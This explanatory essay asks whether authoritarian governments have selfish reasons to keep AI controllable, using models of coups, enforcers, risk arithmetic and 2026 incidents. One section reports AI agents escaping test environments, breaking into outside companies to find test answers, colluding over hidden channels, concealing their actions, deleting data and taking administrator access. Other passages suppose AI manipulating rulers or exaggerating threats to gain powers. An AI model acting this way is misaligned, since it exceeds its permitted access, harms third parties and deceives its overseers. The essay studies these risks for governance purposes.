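# Authoritarian governments' self-interest in keeping AI systems controllable

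## What does it mean for a government to keep AI under control?

Under an authoritarian government, voters cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Those rulers and the institutions that keep them in power make up the regime. Several such governments use artificial intelligence (AI) for censorship, surveillance and policing, and much of the worry about them concerns what AI will let them do to the people they rule. But AI could also threaten the rulers. A regime depends on having its orders carried out, so it is at risk if it hands some of that work to AI systems that then do something else. It may therefore have a selfish reason to want AI that obeys and that it can switch off. Researchers in AI governance, the study of how states and institutions manage AI, have not settled how strong that reason is or whether it changes what these governments build, buy and forbid. Most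 of the evidence comes from China, which combines one-party rule with AI developers not far behind the leading American ones. Russia and the Gulf monarchies offer comparisons.

No ruler arrests people in person. He relies on enforcers, the soldiers, police, auxiliaries, censors and neighbourhood monitors who carry out the regime's coercion, and he cannot take their work for granted. Economists call this the principal-agent problem: the difficulty of getting someone, or something, to act for you when its aims or information differ from yours. The ruler wants a square cleared. The officer on the spot may not want to shoot his neighbours, or may report that the square is empty when it is full. A machine has no neighbours, which is part of its appeal, but it can still have information that the ruler lacks and it can still work towards something he did not order. (The economist's "agent" is anyone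 who acts for another. An "AI agent" is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks through software or equipment with little human direction.)

### Five meanings of control

People often mean different things by keeping AI under control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies made this point about China in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on a speech Xi Jinping gave in July 2026. The word 可控, "controllable", appears throughout Chinese AI policy, and she notes that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Control can also mean human approval of particular actions, or the ability to correct or stop a system that pursues its own aims, and both meanings matter here.

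An example helps distinguish the five. Suppose the police in a large city install software that reads camera footage, phone records and informers' reports, scores residents by how likely they are to join a protest, answers officers' questions in ordinary language, and sends patrols to particular addresses.

Political control means controlling what the system says, so that an officer who asks about a banned movement gets the official line or a refusal. The developer can mostly achieve this by filtering the training data and screening the answers. These measures don't affect how the system directs patrols, so software that has never said anything disloyal can still send officers to the wrong house.

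Security against hackers keeps outsiders from reading or altering the system, such as a foreign intelligence service that wants to remove its contacts from a list of suspects. Independence from foreign suppliers protects against the company that sold the chips or the model, or the government behind it, later cutting off supply. Buying from domestic suppliers removes that risk, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone in the country understands the system.

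Approval, or keeping a human in the loop, means that a person must authorize an action before the machine carries it out. In the police system, a duty officer confirms each dispatch. The usefulness of this check depends on whether the officer has the time and information to disagree. If the software proposes four hundred dispatches a shift and the officer sees only the evidence it selected, the approval is close to a formality.

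The last meaning of control is the ability to correct a system that has "aims of its own". A system has such aims if its actions consistently work towards a result its operators did not intend, and keep doing so around obstacles. It need not be conscious or resentful. Suppose the developer trained the police system to reduce the number of recorded disturbances, and the software does so by discarding reports. The commander has control in this sense if they can discover the problem, change what the system is working towards, and shut it down if the change fails. Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or operators intend, is supposed to make such interventions rare. Correction is different from approval, and a regulator can ask for both. The Reserve Bank of India did so in draft guidance for lenders in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant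 loss of control’*. The draft calls for human oversight and the means to override, suspend or deactivate a model, with a kill switch if necessary.

When correction fails, the result is usually called loss of control, meaning that AI systems act outside anyone's effective command and nobody can readily correct or stop them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, uses nearly the same definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability and apart from malicious use. Nominees of China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sat on the report's advisory panel, but they gave only technical feedback, so their presence shows little more than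 that those governments are familiar with the term.

Unreliability and misalignment need different remedies. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the UN experts explaining that greater competence usually reduces random mistakes but can strengthen the unwanted behaviour of a system with a bad objective. For example, a more competent police system would misidentify fewer faces, but if it was also suppressing reports of disturbances, it would become better at that too.

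A government can have some of these kinds of control and lack others. A regime that buys its police software from a domestic firm, runs it on a closed network and trains it to repeat the party line has independence, security and political control. But the regime lacks approval and correction if the software dispatches patrols automatically and nobody can tell what its scores measure. A small monarchy that leases a foreign model, requires an officer to approve every arrest and has tested the shutdown procedure is in roughly the opposite position.

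It also matters who has control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that one group can control a situation that another has lost control of. The paper lists four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set and reset goals. There must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The system needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way, for which the paper borrows the term "requisite variety". The goals of the system's parts must also fit the goals of the whole.

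Applying this to the police system reveals a case that the five meanings alone would miss. The software could obey the city's police chief perfectly while he uses it to hide unrest from the capital and keep files on his rivals. The chief would see nothing wrong, but the ruler would have lost the sensing part of his loop. Chin and colleagues hold that a ruler can lose control in this way without any AI taking it. The residents have no control whether the software serves the chief or the ruler. A regime that makes AI controllable makes it controllable by the regime, which may or may not make anyone else safer.

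### What happened in 2026

Until recently, most examples of AI systems escaping their operators' control came from thought experiments and laboratory demonstrations. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each acknowledged that agents running on their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without authorisation.

The largest case came to light in July. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its public products have, in an environment that should have had no internet connection. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out, exchanged messages over an unauthorised channel, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to find answers to the test. They obtained some private data and a range of credentials. Hugging Face reported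 the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that roughly 700 agents had acted together and had often tried to hide what they had done, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

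OpenAI published some of the text that the agents generated while working through the problem. In one passage, an agent calls the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and then carries on with it. At one point the group held back because one agent had told the others to wait. At another, an agent paused over a doubtful step, and a second agent told it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. The agents were taking orders from each other, which may be the part of the story that a ruler would find most uncomfortable.

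This was partly a loss of control. The agents were acting outside OpenAI's command, and no human directed the individual steps, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Still, OpenAI began shutting the tests down once an alert on 19 July led it to look. It had been slow to notice what was happening. The first message on the unauthorised channel dates from 12 May. An internal team saw some of the activity later that month, but the people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not grasp what it meant. Their repairs happened to wipe the channel, and by 8 July the agents had built another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signals. OpenAI could probably have stopped the agents at any point in those ten weeks if it had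 seen clearly what they were doing. It is harder to say how much longer it could have done so, because by 19 July the agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Anthropic's cases were smaller. The company disclosed three in July and a fourth in September, all from tests that someone had connected to the internet by mistake. In one, a model reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, a model uploaded a malicious software package that real systems then installed. A company-wide review of 141,006 test sessions did not find the fourth incident, which dated from January, because it had missed a set of sessions.

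Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, during tests run by the security firm Irregular. Google confirmed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. In the Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google says that the model stopped each time it became clear that the company was real, and that no damage was done. The same article links Irregular to the Hugging Face breach, a link that does not fit OpenAI's description of internal evaluations. Meta disclosed a related case but denied that it involved an escape from a secure environment or an advanced attack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The problem is not limited to American models. In December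 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, described unauthorised attempts to mine cryptocurrency, according to the Hindustan Times.

Most of this is based on the companies' own accounts. METR and Redwood examined the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and METR did not have full access to company data.

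A sceptic can also say that these were botched tests, and that the lesson is to run tests properly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepts that neglect of basic cybersecurity is the default explanation. But it worries more about the training itself, which as now practised can produce agents that pursue their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. That position seems about right. Everything in the 2026 cases was recoverable, but the sceptic's reading should not much reassure a government considering giving such agents access to its police networks, because it should expect its own staff to misconfigure them too.

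### A strong thesis and a weak one

The claim that authoritarian self-interest favours controllable AI has a strong and a weak version. According to the strong version, regimes will fund the research and testing that lets them correct and stop their systems, and will leave arrests and the use of force to human enforcers who answer to them. They will also slow automation wherever they are unsure of their control, even if they lose some efficiency or fall behind a rival. According to the weak version, they will do these things only where they sacrifice little by doing so.

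In the imaginary city, a regime that fits the strong form delays automatic patrol dispatch for two years while a laboratory tries to make the software misbehave. Meanwhile, it keeps paying several thousand officers whom the software might have replaced. A regime that fits the weak form switches the system on after requiring a click from the duty officer for every dispatch.

The two regimes can look alike from a distance, since both will say that AI must remain controllable and both will have a regulation to point to. The difference is whether the regime gave something up for the sake of correction, rather than for one of the other four kinds of control. A regime that strictly censors chatbots, for example, makes a sacrifice for political control, and one that bans foreign chips makes a sacrifice for independence. Keeping the officers on the payroll is also ambiguous evidence, since a regime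 may do so because the software does not work very well or because unemployed policemen are dangerous.

Both forms also assume that the ruler sees an AI system he cannot command as a threat to himself. But he has spent his career worrying about officers who might not follow orders, and he may see AI mainly as a way to need fewer of them.

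## Why would a ruler fear an AI that he cannot command?

A ruler would like to depend less on his military officers, who are also among the people most likely to remove him. The military took part in almost half of all leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008, according to counts by the political scientist Milan Svolik cited in Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016). About two-thirds of the changes broke official rules or established conventions, and about a third involved open violence.

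A ruler needs enforcers, but enforcers strong enough to protect him can also refuse his orders or depose him. AI could take over some of their work and would lack ordinary human ambitions. But if it stopped obeying, he could not discipline it as he would a general, and it might gain influence over him. A good deal of political science supports the claims about human enforcers, but the claims about AI rest mostly on analogy and need more scrutiny.

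### Guards who can refuse

Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, traces military intervention in politics back to repression. A dictator has to deter the people he shuts out of power. If they form a mass, organised and potentially violent opposition, only the army can defeat them, and the officers can demand something in return. This is moral hazard, in which someone you depend on can serve himself at your expense. Svolik concludes that intervention is most likely when the threat from the masses is moderate, and his data on a large number of cases support this. The reasoning is roughly that a ruler who faces little unrest can do without the officers, while one who faces a great deal gives them what they want before they take it. When the threat is moderate, both sides may bluff or misjudge. *Preventive Repression* (2018) models a similar problem with the secret police, whose agents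 can use political influence to take a larger share of the spoils from the ruler, or enrich themselves through corruption.

A force strong enough to protect the government is strong enough to overthrow it. Political scientists call this general problem the guardianship dilemma. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue that the usual account overlooks the ruler's enemies. A general who seizes power inherits them, so he has to defeat them as well as the ruler.

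In the model, an army of strength s beats an opponent of strength x with probability s/(s + x). An army's strength is its resources multiplied by its general's competence, and the ruler's defences have strength 1. A loyal general keeps a benefit b if he defeats an outside threat of strength T, so his expected benefit from loyalty is b × s/(s + T). A successful coup raises the benefit to 1, but he must beat the ruler and then the threat, and the attempt lowers his expected benefit by c. His expected benefit from a coup is therefore s/(s + 1) × s/(s + T) − c.

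Suppose, for illustration, that s is 2, b is 0.4 and c is 0.1. If the outside threat has size 1, loyalty is worth 0.27 to the general and a coup 0.34, so he rebels. A larger threat makes a coup less attractive because outsiders are more likely to destroy what he would seize. If the threat has size 4, loyalty is worth 0.13 and a coup 0.12, so he stays loyal even though his army is the same.

McMahon and Slantchev conclude that a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always find some mixture of rewards and restraints that keeps the army loyal, though this sometimes makes the army less effective. But when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does, the ruler may underestimate it and end up with a loyal army that cannot cope, or overestimate it and pay for an army that may turn on him.

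An army can also fail its ruler without attempting a coup, by staying in its barracks. General Xu Qinxian came close to this in 1989, when China's leaders ordered troops into Beijing against the Tiananmen Square protests. *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (Torigian, 2026) reconstructs what he did from a six-hour recording of his closed trial that appeared online in November 2025.

Xu commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based in the province next to Beijing. On 18 May he left the hospital where he was being treated for kidney stones to attend a meeting at regional headquarters. His superiors told him to bring his troops into the capital and enforce martial law. Xu objected that the protests were a political matter and that the police and the Beijing garrison could handle them. He warned that good and bad people were mixed together in the crowds, and that if the operation went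 badly the officers would go down in history as villains. According to the indictment, in the translation accompanying Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025), he said that the Central Military Commission could appoint or dismiss him, but he could not carry out such an order. He asked them to find someone else.

Xu then telephoned the order through to his army anyway. The next day his fellow officers talked him into leading it, and he began giving instructions for the move. He did not know that Yang Shangkun, a vice chairman of the Commission, had decided the night before to strip him of his command. At the trial Xu denied that he had "refused". According to the indictment, he never told his superiors he would carry out the order, which may also be true. He was sentenced to five years in prison.

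Xu's defiance did not stop the crackdown. In his defence, he pointed out that the 38th Group Army had gone to Beijing without him, and that its soldiers served the party, whoever commanded them. The leadership had more reason to fear that other commanders would copy him, and the students heard almost at once that something had happened. Torigian thinks Xi Jinping's greatest fear is that the military will hesitate in an emergency. He quotes an internal speech in which Xi credits the party's survival in 1989 to the army's loyalty.

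Xu's case makes automation look attractive, since software doesn't worry about its place in history. But the party was able to reason with Xu, replace him and imprison him, all within about a year. His objection was also useful as a warning. When the army tried to enter the city on 20 May, residents blocked its way and the attempt failed badly. A machine that carried out the order would have given no warning, so a ruler who automates to avoid refusals may also lose good advice.

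### What changes when the guard is a machine

David Hume wrote that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome could drive his subjects like beasts but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Svolik's *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* (2012) opens with the passage. AI seems to offer rulers a way around the need to win over their guards. If software finds the dissidents, chooses which to pursue and directs the equipment that stops them, the ruler has fewer guards whose opinions matter.

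A ruler's usual methods of keeping guards loyal depend on their being people. He can promote officers from a group that does well out of the regime, keep them short of resources, or build a second force to watch the first. In McMahon and Slantchev's terms, he can raise b, the general's reward for loyalty, or lower s, the general's strength. A rival force or a limit on access to weapons might restrain a machine too, but rewards and punishments only work on someone who wants what the ruler can give or fears what he can take away. As Robinson puts it in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review of Harari's 2024 book, you can't send an AI to the gulag. Scott Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that legal sanctions neither motivate nor restrain autonomous AI, and that authoritarian states are as exposed to this problem as any others.

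A ruler's inability to punish an AI is, by itself, a weak reason to fear it. He has no need to punish it if he can retrain it or switch it off, and he can still imprison the engineers. The inability matters once he can no longer correct the system, either because it conceals what it is doing or because it runs on machines that nobody loyal to him can reach. He could still offer exile and a pension to a general who had barricaded himself in the defence ministry, but it is not clear what he could offer an AI.

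The gap in knowledge could also get worse. McMahon and Slantchev argue that a ruler is in trouble when his general understands the threat better than he does. An AI system that reads every informer's report would understand it better than any general, and the ruler would probably ask the same system how large the threat was. If the system had learned in training that its operators gave it wider powers whenever it reported more danger, it might exaggerate the threat, and he could not tell unless he had kept a second source of information.

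In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Nathan Gardels of Noema magazine about *Nexus*, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari says that an autocrat's biggest fear is a subordinate who becomes more powerful than him and whom he does not know how to control. Generals, governors and relatives killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while no democratic revolution ever toppled one. A dictator who adopts AI faces the same danger from the AI.

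Harari argues that a dictatorship is easy to capture because one person holds all the power, so whoever controls that person controls the state. Autocrats also tend to be paranoid, a weakness courtiers have long exploited. For an AI, manipulating a paranoid Putin or Maduro would be like "stealing candy from a baby". In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he describes the resulting autocrat as the AI's puppet. The ruler might keep his title and not notice that he had lost control.

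The events of 1989 partly support the claim about concentrated power. By Torigian's account, most of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top decision-making body, thought martial law was a terrible idea. Seven retired generals and two retired marshals appealed for a peaceful solution. Deng Xiaoping decided on martial law anyway. Zhao Ziyang, the general secretary, would not enforce the decision but accepted that it was Deng's to make. Anyone who had persuaded Deng otherwise that week could therefore have changed the army's actions.

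Harari offers less support for the claim that a paranoid ruler's mind would be easy to change. Paranoia can also protect a ruler, because a man who suspects everyone may suspect the machine too. His courtiers have good reason to encourage that suspicion, since the machine competes with them for his attention. The Roman comparison is also incomplete, because ambitious generals wanted to be emperor, whereas an AI system would need some aim that controlling the ruler served. The 2026 incidents suggest that agents can pursue unintended aims around obstacles, but breaking into a company's servers to find test answers is very different from managing a head of state for years.

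A human subordinate, like the police chief whose obedient software hides unrest from the capital, might manipulate the ruler before an AI does. If he controlled what the ruler's own AI adviser saw, he could manipulate the ruler through it, and the ruler might see no practical difference between this and Harari's scenario.

Harari thinks AI could help dictators as well as harm them. The Soviet Union sent its information to a centre where officials could not process it all, and AI might make that kind of state work. The more of the state's information and decisions a ruler passes through an AI system, the more useful it becomes to him, but the more he stands to lose if it stops obeying.

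### The ruler's arithmetic

An example with invented numbers shows when the danger would be large enough to change his mind. Suppose a ruler who relies only on human enforcers has a 12% chance of losing power over the next decade, mostly because they might refuse orders or depose him. Fully automating enforcement lowers that chance to 3% but adds a chance q that he loses control of the AI. He considers that outcome three times as bad as losing power in the ordinary way, because a deposed ruler may at least leave behind a party, a fortune or a living family. If he instead uses AI but lets human officers veto its proposals, the ordinary risk is 7% because some officers may still be disloyal, but they catch most AI failures and cut the chance of losing control to q/5.

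If one point stands for a 1% chance of losing power and q is a percentage, the ruler's total risk is 12 points with humans alone, 3 + 3q with full automation, and 7 + 0.6q with the veto. Adding the risks this way is a simplification, but a small one at these sizes. Full automation beats the veto when 2.4q is less than 4, and the veto beats humans alone when 0.6q is less than 5. He therefore automates fully if q is below about 1.7%, keeps the veto between about 1.7% and 8.3%, and leaves the work to humans alone above that.

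| Chance of losing control (q) | Humans alone | AI with human veto | Full automation | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 7.6 | 6 | Full automation |
| 3% | 12 | 8.8 | 12 | Veto |
| 5% | 12 | 10 | 18 | Veto |
| 10% | 12 | 13 | 33 | Humans alone |

Nobody knows q, so the ruler has to act on an estimate. Suppose q is really 5%, so that his best choice is to keep the veto, with an expected loss of 10 points. If he believes q is 1%, he automates fully, thinking his expected loss is 6 points when it is really 18. If he believes q is 10%, he relies on humans, with an expected loss of 12. The software is the same in each case, and its danger restrains him only to the extent that he recognizes it. Harari makes a similar point about algorithms taking over authoritarian regimes, which he says requires only that the people higher up trust the algorithm enough.

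Mistakenly believing that q is 10% leaves him 2 points worse off than the best choice would, and mistakenly believing that it is 1% leaves him 8 points worse off. A ruler who knew he was unsure of q would therefore do well to lean towards caution.

The factor of three is also a matter of opinion. A ruler who expects his successors to kill him after a coup may see little difference between a coup and losing control of an AI, since he would die either way. If he considers them equally bad, he automates fully up to a q of 5%. If he cares a great deal about what survives him and considers loss of control ten times as bad, he does so only up to 0.5%.

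The veto is also worth having only if officers use it to stop enough failures. If they approve nearly everything and catch only a fifth of the failures, the ruler's loss under the middle option is 7 + 2.4q, and that option is never the best. He then switches directly from full automation to humans alone when q passes 3%. With these numbers, human review has to remove about 44% of the danger for the middle option to be the best choice at any value of q.

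### Would a real ruler reason like this?

A ruler who has survived twenty years of plots has some reason to think he is good at spotting disloyalty. But his skill is probably in reading people. He knows which colonel is in debt and which minister has started dining with a general he distrusts. This skill doesn't help him judge whether an AI system has learned the wrong objective, although his long success may persuade him that it does. He may be just as confident that he could always switch the system off.

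He may also hear only good news. He gets his estimate of q from the officials who bought the system and the company that sold it. If the engineers put the risk at 5% and each of three layers of officials halves the figure before passing it up, the ruler sees a risk of about 0.6% and automates fully. Bad information is a common problem in autocracies, and Xu's five years in prison are unlikely to encourage Chinese officers to give their superiors unwelcome assessments. Torigian leaves open whether today's commanders would see Xu as an inspiration or a warning.

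A ruler who estimates the risk from AI accurately might still automate because he fears his generals more. Armies have long overthrown rulers, and no ruler has yet been overthrown by software. Suppose he thinks his enforcers are twice as dangerous as the example assumed, so that relying on humans alone carries a 24% risk and keeping the veto carries 14%, while full automation stays at 3%. He now automates fully if q is below about 4.6%, and keeps the veto if q is between that and about 16.7%. His fear of AI has not changed, but he will accept nearly three times as much risk from it. This is probably the most serious weakness in the argument, since the regimes that have the most to fear from their own officers are also the most tempted to replace them.

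In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler who knows how serious the threats against him are can keep his officers loyal through rewards and restraints. This suggests that he has less need to replace them with machines. A ruler who is unsure how much danger he faces is the most tempted to do so, but he is unlikely to understand his AI any better than he understands the danger.

Finally, a regime that already uses AI with a human veto would probably remove the veto from one task at a time. If it did so in ten equal steps, each would bring only a tenth of the benefit, so the most risk the ruler should accept at each step would be a tenth of 1.7%, or about one chance in 600 over a decade. It is hard to see how his engineers could tell that from a risk of one in 60.

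## Do autocrats have stronger reasons for control than democracies or firms?

No autocrat, elected president or head of an AI company could tell a risk of one in 600 from a risk of one in 60. The autocrat probably has the most to lose personally if he guesses wrong. But the dangers that give him a reason to want control also tempt him to gamble and make his subordinates reluctant to tell him when something has gone wrong.

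The table shows the usual position of each. The company in the last column builds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

| | Autocrat | Elected leader | Head of a frontier AI firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal loss if AI escapes command | Power, and often liberty or life | Usually office and reputation | Usually the job, reputation and some wealth |
| Expected time in charge | No fixed end, but it can end overnight | Until the next election or term limit | As long as the board and investors are satisfied |
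| Who can block a reckless decision | A few colleagues, or nobody | Courts, legislators, voters | Directors, regulators, sometimes customers |
| Whether bad news reaches the top | Subordinates fear to send it | Press and opposition publish it, except where it is secret | Staff can send it, if they recognise it |

Real leaders are often somewhere between autocrats and elected leaders. For example, a party chief whose colleagues can outvote him has some of an elected leader's constraints, while a president who has filled the courts with allies no longer has all of them.

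### What happens to leaders who fall

The dataset in Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza's *Introducing Archigos* covers leaders in 188 countries between 1875 and 2004. It records how each leader lost power and what happened to them in the following year. An exit is regular if the leader left according to the country's rules and conventions, such as by losing an election or retiring. Most irregular exits involved force or the threat of it.

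| How the leader left | Number | Unpunished | Exile | Prison | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular exit | 1,893 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Irregular exit | 567 | 19% | 43% | 18% | 20% |
| Removal by another state | 72 | 22% | 54% | 22% | 1% |

Leaders who left office irregularly were more than a hundred times as likely to be killed within a year as those who left regularly. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, found a similar pattern for 1919 to 2003, when about 8% of leaders who left regularly suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80% of those who left irregularly.

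These figures group leaders by how they left office and don't directly show whether voters could have removed them. But by Svolik's count, about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships broke the rules. If those dictators fared like the leaders in the second row of the table and the rest fared like those in the first, about 56% of fallen dictators suffered exile, prison or death within a year, compared with about 7% for leaders who lose an election and leave office. The 56% is rough because it combines counts that cover different years, but a large gap would remain even if it were off by a good deal.

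Some other figures look less grim. Of the rulers outside the West who left power after 1989, including those who stepped down peacefully, 6.5% went to jail and 2% met a violent death, according to Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful* (2016). Of 56 transitions to democracy since 1974, Goemans and colleagues count only 16 in which the former dictator went into exile or prison within a year. Pinochet and Jaruzelski are among those who escaped punishment in that first year. But comfortable exile may be harder to find than it used to be. Ferdinand Marcos retired to Hawaii and Idi Amin to a villa in Saudi Arabia, but Political Violence at Glance's *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (2018) notes that more recent rulers such as Muammar Gaddafi have been far less willing to leave.

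None of these leaders fell because of AI, so the data only show what happens to leaders after they fall. Suppose the police software from the earlier example fails for a week during large protests and sends patrols to the wrong districts. An elected leader faces an inquiry and perhaps a bad election. An autocrat may face a crowd at the palace, or a general who has noticed that the palace is badly defended. A moderate failure is therefore much more dangerous to the autocrat than to the elected leader. In a catastrophe that no government could survive, though, the elected leader and the company head would lose everything too, so the autocrat would have no stronger reason for caution than they would.

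### Why high stakes can make a ruler reckless

An autocrat may have the most to lose and still not take the most care. A leader deciding whether to gamble compares the result of failure with what he expects to happen if he doesn't gamble, and an autocrat may expect something terrible in that case too.

The ruler in the earlier example thought that losing control of an AI was three times as bad as losing power in the ordinary way, and he automated fully if the chance of losing control was below about 1.7%. An elected leader who lost power in the ordinary way would return to private life, so she might consider loss of control thirty times as bad as that. If everything else in the example stayed the same, she would automate fully only if the chance was below about 0.17%, a tenth of the risk he would accept.

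There is some evidence from war that leaders behave like this, which political scientists call gambling for resurrection. A leader who expects the same punishment for a small failure as for a large one has little reason to avoid the large one. Goemans describes earlier work in which the fate leaders expected after losing office explained why the German and Russian governments kept fighting the First World War after they realised they were losing. He also describes how Amin sent soldiers into Tanzania in 1978 largely to deal with a revolt in his own army. In the data for 1919 to 2003, leaders who started an international conflict ran a lower risk of irregular removal, while those who lost one ran a higher risk. Starting a conflict was therefore a gamble, and it appealed most to leaders who feared a coup.

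Debs and Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, build a formal model on the same idea. In the model, a leader is more willing to make concessions for peace if the outcome has less effect on his hold on office, and if losing office has milder consequences. They report that the model successfully predicts which kinds of non-democratic regime get involved in wars.

Automating the police differs from invading a neighbour, but to a ruler who fears his own officers, both seem to offer a way to deal with them at the risk of a disaster that may never come. The fates of fallen leaders are good evidence that autocrats have more to fear. They are much weaker evidence that autocrats will be careful with AI, and may even suggest that a ruler already in trouble will be less careful.

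The head of an AI company faces a milder version of the same temptation. If a rival's model makes his own worthless, he may lose the company whether or not he was careful. But he will probably keep his house and his freedom, so he has less reason to be desperate.

### How long they expect to stay

A ruler who expects to stay for twenty years can't leave a slow problem to a successor, as a leader who will soon leave office can. Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance each year of failing badly. The chance that it fails during their remaining time in office is about 8% for a leader with four years left and 33% for a ruler with twenty. The long-serving ruler also has more time to benefit from a slow, careful programme of testing.

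The prospect of a long rule is probably the best argument that autocrats have the stronger motive, but few leaders of any kind stay in office that long. The median leader in the Archigos data held office for 729 days. The top 5% lasted more than 16 years, and the bottom 5% lasted less than three weeks. These figures combine democracies and dictatorships, but a dictator cannot be sure whether his own rule will be long or short. Leaders who seized power irregularly were over three times as likely to lose it irregularly as those who took office by regular means.

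An autocrat's planning horizon can also shrink suddenly. A ruler who has planned for two decades may face a hundred thousand protesters in the main square and need to survive the week. If his engineers tell him then that the new dispatch system needs another year of tests, he may well switch it on that afternoon. An elected leader in a crisis can be just as short-sighted, but she usually knows when her term ends and expects to outlive it.

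### Who can stop them

Deng Xiaoping could order martial law in 1989 despite his colleagues' doubts. An elected leader who wanted to automate arrests would meet more obstacles. A court could suspend the programme, reporters could find people the software wrongly identified, the opposition could campaign for them, and they could sue.

These checks work less well on the security services, whose work is mostly secret. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, following each from the first idea through procurement and testing to oversight. They found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ greatly between the two. Systems run by executive authorities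 often escaped formal oversight, especially in security and military institutions. Weak compliance by users could also nullify human oversight, leaving a person nominally in charge of decisions that the software had in effect made.

The comparison covers only six systems, and the selection depended on which ones had enough public documentation in English. It also concerns governments misusing AI that works, which is a different problem from AI that stops obeying. But it suggests that democracy alone does not guarantee that the duty officer reads what she approves.

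Liability is another uncertain check. Veitch argues that legal ideas such as intention and causation fit autonomous software badly, so some of what it does may be neither legal nor illegal in any useful sense. That seems too pessimistic about the courts, since a judge can make the company that ran the software pay without finding the software guilty. Veitch is more convincing when he points out, drawing on Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, that large technology firms can move across borders while the agencies that enforce the law are often small and short of money. Governments also buy surveillance and security tools from the same firms, and are then reluctant to publish how well those tools work. Trade secrecy law helps to hide the rest, and firms in this position may not need to lobby very hard, although they can afford to.

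Voters punish failures they can see, but don't notice the disasters that careful testing prevents. An elected leader therefore gets little credit for delaying a useful system by two years, whereas an autocrat doesn't need voters' support to delay it.

Inside a company, much depends on rules it wrote for itself. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These documents explain how a developer plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Most such measures were still voluntary in February 2026, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of them into law. A voluntary framework can restrain a chief executive who cares about his reputation or his staff, but if no law requires it, the company can rewrite it when it becomes expensive to follow. In that respect the chief executive resembles an autocrat, who can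 change the law that binds him, except that the company's customers and employees are free to leave.

### The ruler who hears what he wants to hear

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, most directly challenge the idea that autocrats will keep firm control of AI. They treat political systems as feedback systems, in which a government acts and then must find out whether it succeeded. Democracies find out through votes, the press and a legal opposition, which are all flawed but let people say that a policy has failed without going to prison. Autocracies suppress these signals as politically dangerous and rely on statistics and police reports instead.

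Farrell and colleagues argue that machine learning may make it harder for an autocrat to learn what people think, even though it seems to offer a way to find out without letting them say it. Officials rely on the ruler's beliefs when they choose the data and decide what the system should predict, so the forecasts he receives reflect what he already believed.

Suppose two districts have equally many dissidents, and every patrol catches one dissident in either district. Officials distrust the eastern district, so they send 60 patrols there and 40 to the west. The police make 60 arrests in the east and 40 in the west. Software trained on these arrests recommends the same division next year, and the arrests match its forecast. If this continues for ten years, the software will appear to the ruler to have predicted accurately for a decade, even though the districts have had equally many dissidents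 throughout. In a democracy, people in the east might take the police to court and make them explain the figures. Under an autocrat, they would be wiser to keep quiet, and he may take their silence as further proof that the policy works.

The software in this example does exactly what its operators told it to do, but the ruler can no longer notice a mistake. He would therefore also be badly placed to notice a system that had started to work towards a different goal. This makes the argument relevant to loss of control, although Farrell and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias.

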